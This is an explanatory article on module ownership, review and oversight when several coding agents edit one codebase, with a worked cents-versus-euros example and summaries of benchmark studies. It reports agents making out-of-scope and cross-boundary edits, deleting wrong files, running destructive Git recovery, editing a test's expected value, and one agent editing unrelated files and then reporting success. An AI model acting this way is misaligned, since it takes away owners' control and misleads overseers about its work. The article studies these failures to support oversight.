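# Ownership boundaries and oversight when several coding agents share a codebase

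## Modules, owners and coding agents that work in parallel

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. Given a task in plain language, it reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again until the task looks finished. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recalls that six months earlier most developers still worked with one assistant at a time, prompting and reviewing in a tight loop. Many now start several agents on the same code and check in occasionally. Software teams already had habits for deciding who may change which code and who reviews a change before it is accepted. Those habits formed when people wrote the code, slowly enough for others to read it. How well they work when agents write the code and react to one another's changes depends on a few mechanisms that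 almost every software project has.

### One repository, three modules

A company that sells subscriptions, for example, might keep its code in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. A version control system, usually Git, keeps that history. Google's book on software engineering describes such systems as a way both to manage source code and to coordinate the engineers who work on it.

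The repository holds three modules, each with its own files and purpose. Accounts keeps the customer records, payments charges cards and records the payments received, and reports adds up the month's revenue for the finance department. Modules use one another through interfaces. The code in reports calls a function in payments, `monthly_total(month)`, and gets a number back, so it doesn't read the payment records directly. The interface contract is what callers can rely on about that function: its name, input, output, unit (say, cents) and behaviour (say, that it subtracts refunds). Parts of a contract may be unwritten. If somebody changes the unit from cents to euros, payments still works, but every revenue figure in reports becomes a hundred times too small.

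Tests are meant to catch mistakes like this. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might record a payment of 1,250 cents, produce the report, and check that it shows 12.50. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the code and runs the tests automatically on each proposed or merged change, but the tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

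Developers normally edit code on a branch, a line of changes kept separate from the main version. They then open a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line so that CI and other people can check them. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the main version, which later work starts from. The owner of a module is the person, team or agent who must consent to any change to it. In the example, three teams own one module each. Many repositories list the owners in a file that the merge rules can use; in others, ownership is little more than custom.

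Parallel changes clashed long before coding agents existed. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, points out that developers were changing interfaces while others wrote code against the old versions before Git existed. The volume of changes has since grown. Anthropic (2026) reports that merges to its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September. These figures are not quite comparable, because the May figure is an average, while the chart reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic is also not typical. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that customers of its hosting service uploaded code changes 50% more often over the past year, far less than a tenfold increase.

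### What an agent can do, and what holds it back

An agent can do whatever its user account can do from a command line. On a typical developer's machine, it can read all three modules, rewrite any file in them, delete a test, start a database, open a pull request and sometimes merge it. Payments and reports are two folders on the same disk, and nothing on the machine separates them by team unless someone sets that up.

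Instructions are the easiest way to restrict an agent, and the weakest. A developer can write "only touch payments" in the task, or in a standing file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent reads at the start of a session, but nothing enforces the instruction. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports that agents sharing a workspace often violate such instructions and silently overwrite each other's work as a result.

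File permissions do not depend on the model's cooperation, because the program that runs the model blocks the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session that works in its own copy of the repository cannot use the editing tools on the main copy. The program also blocks shell commands that would run in the main copy or that it cannot verify will stay out of it, though *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that commands in PowerShell, a Windows shell, are checked less thoroughly. These permissions protect one copy of the repository from agents working in another, but they do not stop the payments team's agent from changing the reports module in its own copy, since each copy normally contains all three modules. Permissions for individual folders are closer to module ownership, and Anthropic's in-house version control system, Scion, supports them, according to the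 Japanese trade publication @IT.

An agent's edits stay in its isolated copy until they are merged. Merge rules can require that CI passes or that the owner approves before a pull request enters the main version. Such a rule can stop an edit that every earlier restraint let through, provided that the agent's account lacks permission to bypass it, but it also makes changes wait. @IT reports that thousands of changes merge in parallel at Anthropic and that a merge queue that locks the whole repository no longer works there, so the company concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment. A change can therefore reach other agents before those tests have run on it.

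### One orchestrator or several principals

In the simplest arrangement, one party, usually called the orchestrator, divides the work. It may be a person, a fixed script or another agent. In Osmani's example, a parent agent splits the work on a small bookmarks application into a data layer, validation rules and web routes. It starts one subagent on the data layer and another on the validation rules, and each writes a short report when it finishes. The parent waits for both reports before starting the agent for the routes, which reads them. The subagents cannot message each other, and two of them can write to the same file if the parent divides the files carelessly. Claude Code's experimental agent teams add a shared task list from which agents pick their own work, direct messages between agents, and locks that stop two agents from editing the same file at once.

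How should an orchestrator decide which tasks can run side by side? Different files are not enough. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, borrows a test from the theory of concurrent programs. Write $R_A$ for the files that task A reads and $W_A$ for those it writes, and likewise for B. The tasks are independent only if

$$W_A \cap (R_B \cup W_B) = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad W_B \cap (R_A \cup W_A) = \emptyset.$$

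If one agent rewrites the payments interface while another builds a new report on it, they fail the test even though they edit none of the same files. Two agents can also pass the test and still conflict, because both may rely on an assumption that neither file states, such as that amounts are in cents.

The same slides recount an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. When the assignment was to make the Linux kernel start, all sixteen hit the same first bug, fixed it in overlapping ways and ran into merge conflicts. More agents did not help until the engineers changed the assignment by compiling most of the kernel with an existing, trusted compiler and giving each agent a different group of files to get right.

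Agents that share a codebase may work for separate principals, the people or organisations whose instructions they carry out. For example, the payments team and the reports team might each send an agent around the same time, without either team seeing the other's assignment. Cloud services make this easy because a developer can hand a task to an agent that works on a remote machine and returns a pull request. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that an agent which staff call from Slack now lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests. When two agents under the same orchestrator clash, the orchestrator can stop one of them. With separate principals, nobody holds the whole plan and neither team has authority over the other's module, so the teams can rely only on the repository's ownership rules, if it has any.

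Much everyday practice falls between these cases, with one developer running several sessions by hand. Of the 14 participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 split code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One set no boundaries and resolved the conflicts later. Another found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

### A shared directory or a copy each

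Coding agents can all work in one directory or each in its own copy. In a shared directory, every agent reads the latest state of all the files, including other agents' unfinished edits, and can overwrite any of it. *One Trunk, Many Branches* (Hoppe, 2026) describes the usual result: tests run against states of the code that should never have existed, and nobody can tell which agent made which change. The lost authorship is worse for oversight, because an owner who wants to question an edit doesn't know which agent to ask.

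The common remedy is the Git worktree. Claude Code Docs' *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* defines it as a separate working directory with its own files and branch that shares the repository's history with the main copy. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that uses worktrees in a representative way. For each task, the program creates a branch and a worktree, copies in the user's uncommitted edits, and lets the agent work only there. It then merges the agent's changes under a lock so that two merges cannot overlap. An agent in a worktree sees only the code as it stood when its branch began, plus its own edits. It cannot overwrite other agents' files as long as it stays inside its worktree. If two branches have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict at the merge.

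Worktrees only partly isolate agents from one another. As *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out, agents in different worktrees still share network ports, databases and external services unless someone separates those too, so one agent's change to a test database can break another agent's tests. In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" approval that a user gives for a shell command in one worktree generally applies in all worktrees of the repository. KISS Sorcar works directly in the user's files when it finds no usable Git repository. *Claim Plane* (2026) also notes that worktrees "isolate bytes" but do not establish that two planned changes are compatible.

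Giving each agent its own worktree can help a group complete more work, but the evidence is mixed. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared a single agent with a managed group, which worked either in a shared directory with instructions to keep apart or in separate worktrees. On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of writing software libraries, the single agent scored 53.1%, the group in the shared directory 56.1% and the group in worktrees 59.1%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers without being given a file structure to divide, the group in the shared directory did worse than the single agent (55.5% against 57.2%), while the group in worktrees reached 63.3%. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, however, instructions and worktrees performed about equally well on Commit0-Lite, and both lost to a shared workspace that checks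 each edit for conflicts as the agent writes it. This may be because agents who can read each other's new code adapt to it early, a plausible explanation, though it comes from the designers of the winning system. All these scores measure how much of a task was completed, not whether the owner of a piece of code ever saw the changes made to it.

### Scope, boundary and review

Complaints that an agent "touched things it shouldn't have" run together three properties of an edit, and each can occur without the other two.

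An out-of-scope edit is a change that the agent's task neither asked for nor allowed, whoever owns the code. Suppose the payments team asks its agent to fix a rounding error in refunds. The agent fixes it and also renames six functions in the payments module because it found their names unclear. The renaming is out of scope, though a test for the fix would have been within the task on most readings. The agent edited only its own team's module, and the payments team can read the whole pull request before it merges.

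A cross-boundary write is a change an agent makes to a module that belongs to an owner other than the one it works for. Suppose the payments team tells its agent to switch `monthly_total` from cents to euros and update every call to it, including one line in the reports team's module. The agent does so, and the pull request waits until the reports team has approved that line. The edit is still a cross-boundary write, even though it was in scope and reviewed, because the reports team owns the module. The payments team could tell its agent to make the change but could not consent to it on the reports team's behalf.

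An unreviewed write is a change that takes effect before the code's owner, or a reviewer acting for the owner, has judged it. This would happen in the rounding error example if the agent fixed only that error and the repository automatically merged the fix because it passed CI. The edit would be within the agent's task and module, but nobody would have considered whether it was right.

If each agent has its own worktree, a change normally takes effect when it is merged. In a shared directory, it takes effect as soon as the agent saves the file, because the next agent to read the file will build on it. A later pull request covering the whole directory comes too late for a reviewer to catch the change before that happens.

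Whether an edit crosses an ownership boundary also depends on who owns the modules. A single developer might own all three modules and assign one to each of three agents. An agent that then edits a neighbour's files makes an out-of-scope edit but crosses no ownership boundary. If the developer has made each agent the owner of its module, so that changes there need that agent's consent, the same edit is also a cross-boundary write. One edit can have all three properties. For example, an agent might get a failing test to pass by changing another team's module, which its task never mentioned, and the repository might merge the change before that team has looked at it.

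## How a failing test leads one agent to edit another's module

The test failure usually starts with an ordinary change in another module. In the subscription company's repository, the accounts module has a function, `get_balance(customer)`, that returns what a customer owes. It has always returned euros, so a debt of twelve and a half euros comes back as 12.50. To eliminate rounding errors, the accounts team tells its agent to store and return all amounts in whole cents. The agent makes the change and updates the tests in accounts. The function now returns 1250 for the same debt.

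Two other modules call that function. The payments module multiplies the balance by 100 because its card processor takes amounts in cents, and one of its tests checks that a debt of €12.50 leads to a charge of 1,250 cents. After the change, the charge comes to 125,000 cents and the test fails. The reports module prints the balance with a euro sign in a monthly list of unpaid bills. It has no test that checks the unit, so the list now shows the customer's debt as €1,250.00 and no test fails there.

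Which agent sees the failing test depends on when the tests run. If CI runs every module's tests on the accounts pull request, the accounts agent sees the failure and may be tempted to edit the payments code. If CI runs only the accounts tests before the merge, the accounts agent never learns of the problem. Davis, who writes about developer tools for GitHub, says one common fault in multi-agent workflows is that an agent ships a change that fails a downstream check it didn't know existed. The failure then reaches the payments agent while it is working on something else, such as refunds by instalment.

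Any edit the payments agent now makes to get rid of the failure is a reactive repair, meaning one made because another agent's change caused a failure, not because the agent's own task called for it. A reactive repair can stay inside the agent's own module.

### Five responses to one failing test

The payments agent has roughly five options. For the customer who owes €12.50, they lead to these results:

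| Response of the payments agent | Module edited | Amount charged | Debt shown in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the multiplication by 100 | payments | €12.50 | €1,250.00 |
| Make `get_balance` return euros again | accounts | €12.50 | €12.50 |
| Change the expected value in the test | payments | €1,250.00 | €1,250.00 |
| Add a conversion from cents to euros | payments or accounts | €12.50 | €1,250.00 |
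| Report the failure and edit nothing | none | €1,250.00 if the code goes live | €1,250.00 until somebody acts |

Removing the multiplication is the right fix for payments if the accounts team means to keep cents. But the failing test was the only sign in the repository that the unit had changed, and the fix removes that sign. The payments agent has learned that every caller of `get_balance` is off by a factor of 100. Unless it tells someone, reports will stay wrong even though every test passes.

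Changing the accounts function back to euros is a cross-boundary write. It is the only one of the four edits that also repairs reports, though only by accident, and it undoes the change the accounts team asked for. The accounts agent's updated test now fails, so that agent may make the next reactive repair. If it had written no test for the new unit, all tests would pass, and the accounts team would still believe that its function returns cents.

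Changing the test has the worst result, because customers then pay a hundred times what they owe. The test belongs to the payments module, so a rule that only forbids edits across ownership boundaries would allow this change. In the set-up that *ExecCritic* (2026) describes, one agent writes the tests, the surrounding program keeps them fixed, and a second agent may revise only the source code. Under this arrangement the payments agent could not change the expected value, though it could still edit the accounts module.

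A conversion in payments works only until accounts changes units again. Suppose the payments agent divides the balance by 100 and leaves the old multiplication in place. If the accounts team later hears about the absurd figures in reports and goes back to euros, payments will divide 12.50 by 100, multiply it by 100 again, and charge 12.5 cents, and its test will fail again. An agent could instead add a new function to accounts, `get_balance_in_euros()`. This cross-boundary write breaks nothing, but reports would still call the old function.

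Reporting the failure takes time, since the payments agent has to wait or finish its work with a failing test. But it lets the people who know why the unit changed decide whether it should stay changed. They may also ask who else calls the function and discover that reports does. If the owner simply replies "we use cents now", reports is still wrong, as it was with the local fix. Until the question is settled, the test keeps failing for every other agent that runs it, and any of them may decide to repair it.

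### Why the edit in accounts is tempting

The payments agent's instructions probably include something like "make sure all tests pass", which covers the new failure regardless of who caused it. The agent can also write to accounts as easily as to payments. Agents stray from their tasks even without a failing test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found edits to unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks.

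The test output gives a file, a line and two numbers, 1,250 and 125,000. Tracing the second number back to `get_balance` is competent debugging, but it doesn't settle who may change the function. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study on a company's repository, notes that a file can be relevant to a maintenance task and still be inappropriate to edit. The test output doesn't show whether the agent should edit this one. It doesn't name the accounts team or mention rounding errors, and to an agent working on refunds, a function that returned 12.50 yesterday and 1250 today looks broken.

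In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that agents overwrote each other's work more often when they could see the history of each other's edits, although the researchers had expected the history to help. Two agents took turns in one workspace, each with a request from a different developer. A handoff counted as an overwrite if the receiving agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. Overwrites rose from 15% of handoffs without the history to 30% with it. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with the history often compared the other's edits with their own request and mistook them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. The history showed who had changed what, but not the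 request behind the change. The researchers did not test whether showing that request would have made the agents more careful in these handoffs.

Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and leave a harmful change alone. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted small conflicting edits into the code while an agent was working on it, with a message attributing them to the user. Across nine models, the share of solved tasks fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting code was still there at the end. In other failed runs, the agent replaced it without properly checking the result. An agent may give more weight to a message from the user than to a stranger's commit. The two experiments also differ in which response was the mistake, although a failing test looks the same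 in both. Tan and colleagues' edits were wrong by design, so the agent should have reworked them, whereas the accounts team changed its unit on purpose.

An agent may also rewrite working code when no test fails. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex CLI worked on projects whose AGENTS.md file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs it rewrote the code to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never did this, and Codex CLI stopped once the experimenters added one sentence to the instructions. In those 20 runs, Codex CLI treated the file it was given as the standard and the existing code as the error, which is how the payments agent would come to "fix" accounts.

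### How the edit escapes its owner

If the payments agent restores euros in the accounts module, its edit can take effect in at least five ways before the accounts team, or a reviewer acting for the team, has assessed the change.

In a shared directory, an agent can change another agent's module just by saving the file. The accounts agent may later commit the whole directory, including the restored line, under its own name. In *Aegis OS* (2026), three agents started from the same version of a file. Each changed a different function and wrote the file back directly, and only the last agent's change survived. In ten further trials, two agents made conflicting changes to the same function, and direct writing never produced a warning. The experiment is used to promote a system built to prevent such losses, so the test case favours that system, but saving a file does involve no check.

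The bug report *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* describes what happened to a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, in summer 2026. According to the report, several subagents overwrote one another's edits during a large restructuring in one directory. An agent then tried to recover with Git commands that discard uncommitted work, which also deleted policy files the user had never committed. Cursor's staff replied that an automatic mode had let the agent run such commands without asking. Git had no record of the lost work, so an owner could not review it afterwards.

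When each agent has its own copy of the codebase, the edit is part of a pull request, often one about something else. The payments agent's pull request might be titled "Refunds by instalment" and change fourteen files, including `accounts/balance.py`. The payments reviewer checks whether the refunds work. Unless a rule requires the accounts team to approve changes to that file, the team gets no notification.

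Reactive repairs are especially likely to merge automatically, because the agent wrote the edit to make a failing test pass and the merge rule requires only passing tests. Passing proves little if the tests are weak. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites research in which about one in five of the leading agents' patches that had passed weaker tests failed once the tests were strengthened. Those were benchmark patches, so the rate at any particular company could be quite different. In the example, the restored function merges automatically if accounts has no test that expects cents.

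A merge rule may require an approval without requiring it from the module's owner. The payments team could have a reviewing agent that checks whether a change fixes the failure without breaking refunds. That agent could correctly approve the edit by that standard, but it acts for payments. *ExecCritic* warns that two separate agents can share a mistaken interpretation of an issue. In this case, the editing and reviewing agents might both mistakenly believe that `get_balance` is broken.

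An agent whose job is to clean up may also make the edit after the merge. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, an account of Cursor's research on running very many agents at once, recommends a system that tolerates a small rate of errors in the shared code. An agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release, so it needs to work across the whole codebase. If it restores euros in accounts overnight, the accounts team can find out the next morning if someone checks the history.

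### A simple model of how repairs spread

A repair in another team's module can itself break something, which prompts another repair. The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Suppose that each write breaks $k$ modules, and that agents repair a share $q$ of those failures by a further cross-boundary write. Each write then leads on average to $m = kq$ more writes, each of those leads to $m$ more, and the expected total, counting the original change, is

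$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{for } m < 1.$$

With $k = 2$ and $q = 0.3$, $m$ is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 writes, including the original. If agents deal with each failure independently, 49% of the original changes lead to no cross-boundary repair ($0.7^2$), while a few set off long chains. The average rises steeply with $q$, to 5 writes at $q = 0.4$ and 10 at $q = 0.45$. At $q = 0.5$, $m$ reaches 1. Every chain still ends, but a few run so long that the average is infinite. Above $q = 0.5$, some chains never end; at $q = 0.6$, that would be 56% of them.

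The model assumes that a repair breaks as many modules as the change that prompted it, that $k$ and $q$ stay the same along the chain, that each failure gets at most one repair, and that there are always more modules to break. Most repairs are probably smaller than the changes behind them, which lowers $k$, but repairing a widely used module raises it. Several agents may also repair the same failure at once. A real codebase has a limited number of modules, so a long chain must return to modules that agents have already edited.

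$k$ counts only the failures that a test detects, so Reports adds nothing to it even though its figures are wrong. If the reports team wrote the missing test, $k$ would rise and the model would predict more repairs, yet the company would be better off for knowing about the error. The number of writes is therefore a poor measure of harm. But when $m$ is close to 1, the total in the model is very sensitive to small changes in $m$, so a rule that sent even a few more failures to the owner, instead of letting agents repair them across the boundary, could shorten the chains a great deal.

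### Two agents that undo each other

Even two agents can keep reversing each other's edits to a single line of code endlessly if each judges its edits only by its own tests. Suppose that payments also has a test that calls `get_balance` directly and expects 12.50, while the test in accounts expects 1250. No return value can satisfy both. The payments agent restores euros, and its tests pass. The accounts agent then finds its change gone and its own test failing, so it changes the line back to cents.

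Unlike the chains in the model, this loop doesn't involve chance. If both agents keep responding in the same way, it continues until a spending limit or a person stops it. One of the agents could also end it by changing a test, or by proposing a second function so that both units are available under different names. If the merge rules require a pull request to pass only its own module's tests, the two versions keep replacing each other in the main version of the code. If the rules require it to pass every test, neither version can merge.

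Mediratta and colleagues observed short versions of this pattern. In 85 of their 155 pairs of requests, the two developers wanted changes to the same code that conflicted when simply combined, though a solution that satisfied both always existed. On these pairs, 23% of handoffs were overwrites, compared with 5% on pairs where the requests complemented each other. Overwrites mostly hurt the first agent, whose requirement passed the tests in 37% of sequential runs with an overwrite and 73% of those without one. The second agent's pass rate hardly changed.

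In runs where each agent had two turns, the researchers also counted redos, in which one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the first restores them on its next turn. Redos occurred in 15% of runs without the edit history and 39% with it. The history made old work easy to restore, and agents used Git's commands for returning to an earlier version in 31% of redos with it, compared with 7% without. Four turns are too few to tell whether any pair would have continued indefinitely. The agents also worked from written requests, not failing tests. The measures compare lines of text, so they count a rewrite that preserves behaviour as an overwrite. Still, these agents undid each other's work even though a joint solution always existed. Agents working for two teams with truly incompatible tests would have less to converge on.

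### Reactive repair in large agent projects

The closest documented case is Lin's project at Cursor, in which a large group of agents built a web browser over a week, making up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Planning agents divided the work, and each worker received one task and its own copy of the repository. At one stage the system required the code to be fully correct before every commit, so a single small error, such as a changed interface or a typo, brought everything to a halt. "Workers would go outside their scope and start fixing irrelevant things," Lin writes, and many agents interfered with one another's attempts to fix the same fault. As in the `get_balance` example, but on a larger scale, an interface change could lead agents with other tasks to attempt repairs.

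Lin's remedy was to allow some errors in commits, so that a worker could leave a fault to the agent responsible for that part of the code. He reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, but gives no figures for it or for how many workers had left their scope before the change. The account comes from the company that was developing the system. The browser was also a research project that Cursor didn't intend for outside use, so a steady supply of small errors did less harm there than it would in a payments system.

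In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (dated 5 February 2026 in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*), Carlini describes how sixteen agents worked on Anthropic's C compiler. Each agent cloned the repository into its own container, picked a task and wrote a small text file so that no other agent would start on it. After finishing, it merged the other agents' latest changes into its own copy and pushed the result to the shared repository. There was no orchestrator, and Carlini mentions neither code owners nor a review before the push. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them themselves.

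Carlini confirms that the agents overwrote one another's fixes when they all got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel task. This presumably happened while they were resolving conflicts, since each had its own copy of the code. He also confirms that, near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added features. He responded with a CI system and stricter enforcement to keep new commits from breaking existing code, but new features and bug fixes were still breaking things as the compiler neared the limits of what the model could do. He gives no counts for any of this. The compiler was usable nonetheless, and Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

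Stricter checks may have helped Carlini and hurt Lin partly because of the difference in scale and partly because of who had to deal with a failure. Carlini's checks stopped the agent whose own commit broke something, and that agent knew what it had been trying to do. Under Lin's requirement, an error already in the code blocked every worker, including hundreds that had nothing to do with it. If that reading is right, strict testing leads agents to edit outside their scope mainly when it holds up agents that did not cause the failure. Neither account includes a direct test of this.

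An agent that suspects interference can also respond without editing another agent's code. *Relic* (2026) cites an incident at the AI company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes in shared code, suspected its subagents, and told the agents advising it on research to only read files.

A repair can also pass its tests and cause a failure much later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such delayed harm in 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Agents carried out each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so on average the difference in results reflects the code that the agent inherited. Five coding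 systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs in total.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the tests of all earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. As a check, the researchers compared the first task in each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, and found a difference of only 1.8 points in the other direction.

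One of the study's cases shows a delayed failure. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks some names that the old code used. The human developer had defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that its task touched. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project's later code was added, and some of it relied on the module-wide definitions. On the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version, with errors in code unrelated to the request. The payments agent makes much the same mistake when it corrects its own calculation and leaves reports alone.

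However, that case is not typical of the results. The loss was concentrated in 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs, where the agent's own earlier code already failed tests for earlier tasks. In the other 647, where all earlier tests still passed, agents did about as well from their own code as from the developers' (2.3 points better from their own, with an interval that includes zero). So the study mostly shows changes that had already broken something without the agent seeing it, because the tests were hidden, rather than sound-looking changes that caused problems only later.

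The hidden tests also explain why the agents in the study repaired so little. When agents inherited failures, only 1.9% of the runs ended with all the accumulated tests passing. In one case, an agent read its own faulty logic and copied it into the next feature. The agents saw no failing tests, which fits the idea that a visible failure triggers reactive repair, but Pan and colleagues ran no comparison with visible tests. They also studied agents continuing their own work, not another agent's.

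None of these sources measures how often a reactive repair crosses an ownership boundary. The agents in Lin's and Carlini's projects all worked for one principal, and Pan and colleagues' repositories had no owners whose consent an agent could bypass. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers 1,062 runs in which a main agent could start parallel subagents, and identifies 804 instances of failed coordination. Of these, 213 involved concurrent writes, including 120 overwritten deliverables, 42 collisions in the same file, and only 5 "cross-file scope collisions". But these categories describe how writes collided, not why an agent made them, and all the subagents served the same main agent. To measure the rate, researchers would have to record which failing test preceded each edit, whose change caused the failure, and who owned the edited file.

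## How often coding agents edit more than their task allows

The rate of cross-boundary repairs is unknown, but researchers have measured how often an agent working alone makes out-of-scope edits. The two rates may differ, because an agent working alone has no other agent's changes to react to. But an agent that makes out-of-scope edits without such a trigger will probably also make them when a test fails.

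*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* is a benchmark of 7,427 small tasks from 115 GitHub repositories, divided into three families. In the first, the agent writes the missing code of a single function. In the second, it deletes a file or moves a function to a different file. In the third, it only runs or tests a function and should leave the repository unchanged. The researchers tested ten combinations of agent and model on 1,000 tasks each, with 600 from the first family and 200 from each of the other two.

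The highest rate among the benchmark's eleven measures, 98.5%, is the share of runs in which the agent failed to open every file on a list or opened other files, so it doesn't measure editing. Four of the measures directly cover edits that go too far. Among these, File Update counts runs in which the agent modified an existing file without being asked to, and File Delete counts runs in which it deleted one without being asked to. Context measures whether code around the target changed in the file the agent was supposed to edit. A program breaks the code down into imports, variables, classes and functions, and compares them with a reference version.

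Body Change covers different parts of a function depending on the task. When the agent has to write a function, its code is supposed to change, so the program compares only the docstring, the plain-language description at the top of the function. When the agent moves, runs or tests a function, the program compares the whole function. All four measures are yes or no for each run, so rewording one sentence of a docstring counts as much as deleting the docstring, and one unrelated file counts as much as ten.

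The table gives the share of runs, in percent. OpenHands, smolagents and Agno are open-source agent programs that can run different models.

| Agent and model | Docstring changed, writing functions | Surrounding code changed, writing functions | Unrelated file changed, writing functions | Unrelated file changed, moving and deleting | Unrelated file changed, running and testing | Wrong file deleted, moving and deleting |
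|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.0 |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
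| Agno, GPT-5 | 31.0 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Agno, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

All four models were at least a year old by October 2026, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

### Which of these edits do harm

The first column has the largest numbers, but the edits it counts are probably the least harmful. The 50.5% rate of "unintended modification of user inputs" in the abstract of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* covers only changes to docstrings by GPT-5 in smolagents. In a typical example, an agent correctly wrote a function's missing code and also reworded the description above it. This might irritate a reviewer, but it doesn't change how the program runs.

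Changes to surrounding code are harder to judge. Some could break other functions in the file, but an import that the agent's own solution needs could also count as a change, because the comparison is with only one reference version. In every combination, agents left function signatures (names and parameters) unchanged in more than 95% of runs, though a function can keep its signature and still behave differently, for example by returning cents instead of euros.

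Edits to unrelated files matter most for ownership. They were rare (0 to 3.2%) when the task was to write one function, and more common when the agent had to get something to run. The last family combines two kinds of task with very different rates. GPT-5 in OpenHands changed unrelated files in 2 of 100 tasks that asked it to run a function and in 24 of 100 that asked it to test one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands, the figures were 14 and 46.

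One published case closely resembles a reactive repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working in smolagents, had to test one function in boto, a library for Amazon's cloud services. It ran into compatibility problems, edited two source files that nobody had mentioned so that its test would run, and reported that it had tested the function successfully. The payments agent might make the same kind of edit, though in this case no other agent's change had caused the problems. In a worse case, the same model and framework had to run a function in a text-summarising library. The agent overwrote one of the library's source files with dummy content, ran the function, then deleted the file while cleaning up.

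The high deletion rates come almost entirely from one kind of task, in which the agent has to find and delete the single file that doesn't belong in a folder. GPT-5 in smolagents deleted a wrong file in 92% of those tasks and in at most 4% of any other kind. The researchers found that agents skipped the analysis of imports that would have identified the right file. The owner loses a file either way, but an agent that had permission to delete a file and chose the wrong one needs a different remedy than an agent that goes beyond its task.

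A low rate of unwanted edits can also mislead, because an agent that does nothing makes none. Agno with GPT-5 changed no unrelated files in the running and testing tasks, but it also failed to do what the task asked in 98% of them.

### Whether a better prompt would help

The researchers argue that these are failures of action control, meaning that agents misuse tools that allow too much, and that better prompting could not fix them. They base this partly on the same model behaving differently in different agent programs. They trace OpenHands's high rate of unrelated edits to its file tool, which combines reading and writing and keeps write access even when a task only needs reading. The tool can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Coder had the same one and changed no unrelated files in 200 running and testing tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed unrelated files in 60.

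Their remedy, CODE-KIT, consists of twelve written rules and five special tools, such as one that can replace only the body of a named function. Another language model selects the rules and tools that suit each task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CODE-KIT reduced the average over all eleven measures by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. The researchers also tested the rules and the tools separately. The table shows the results for unrelated edits and for the share of runs in which the agent didn't fully complete the task, again in percent.

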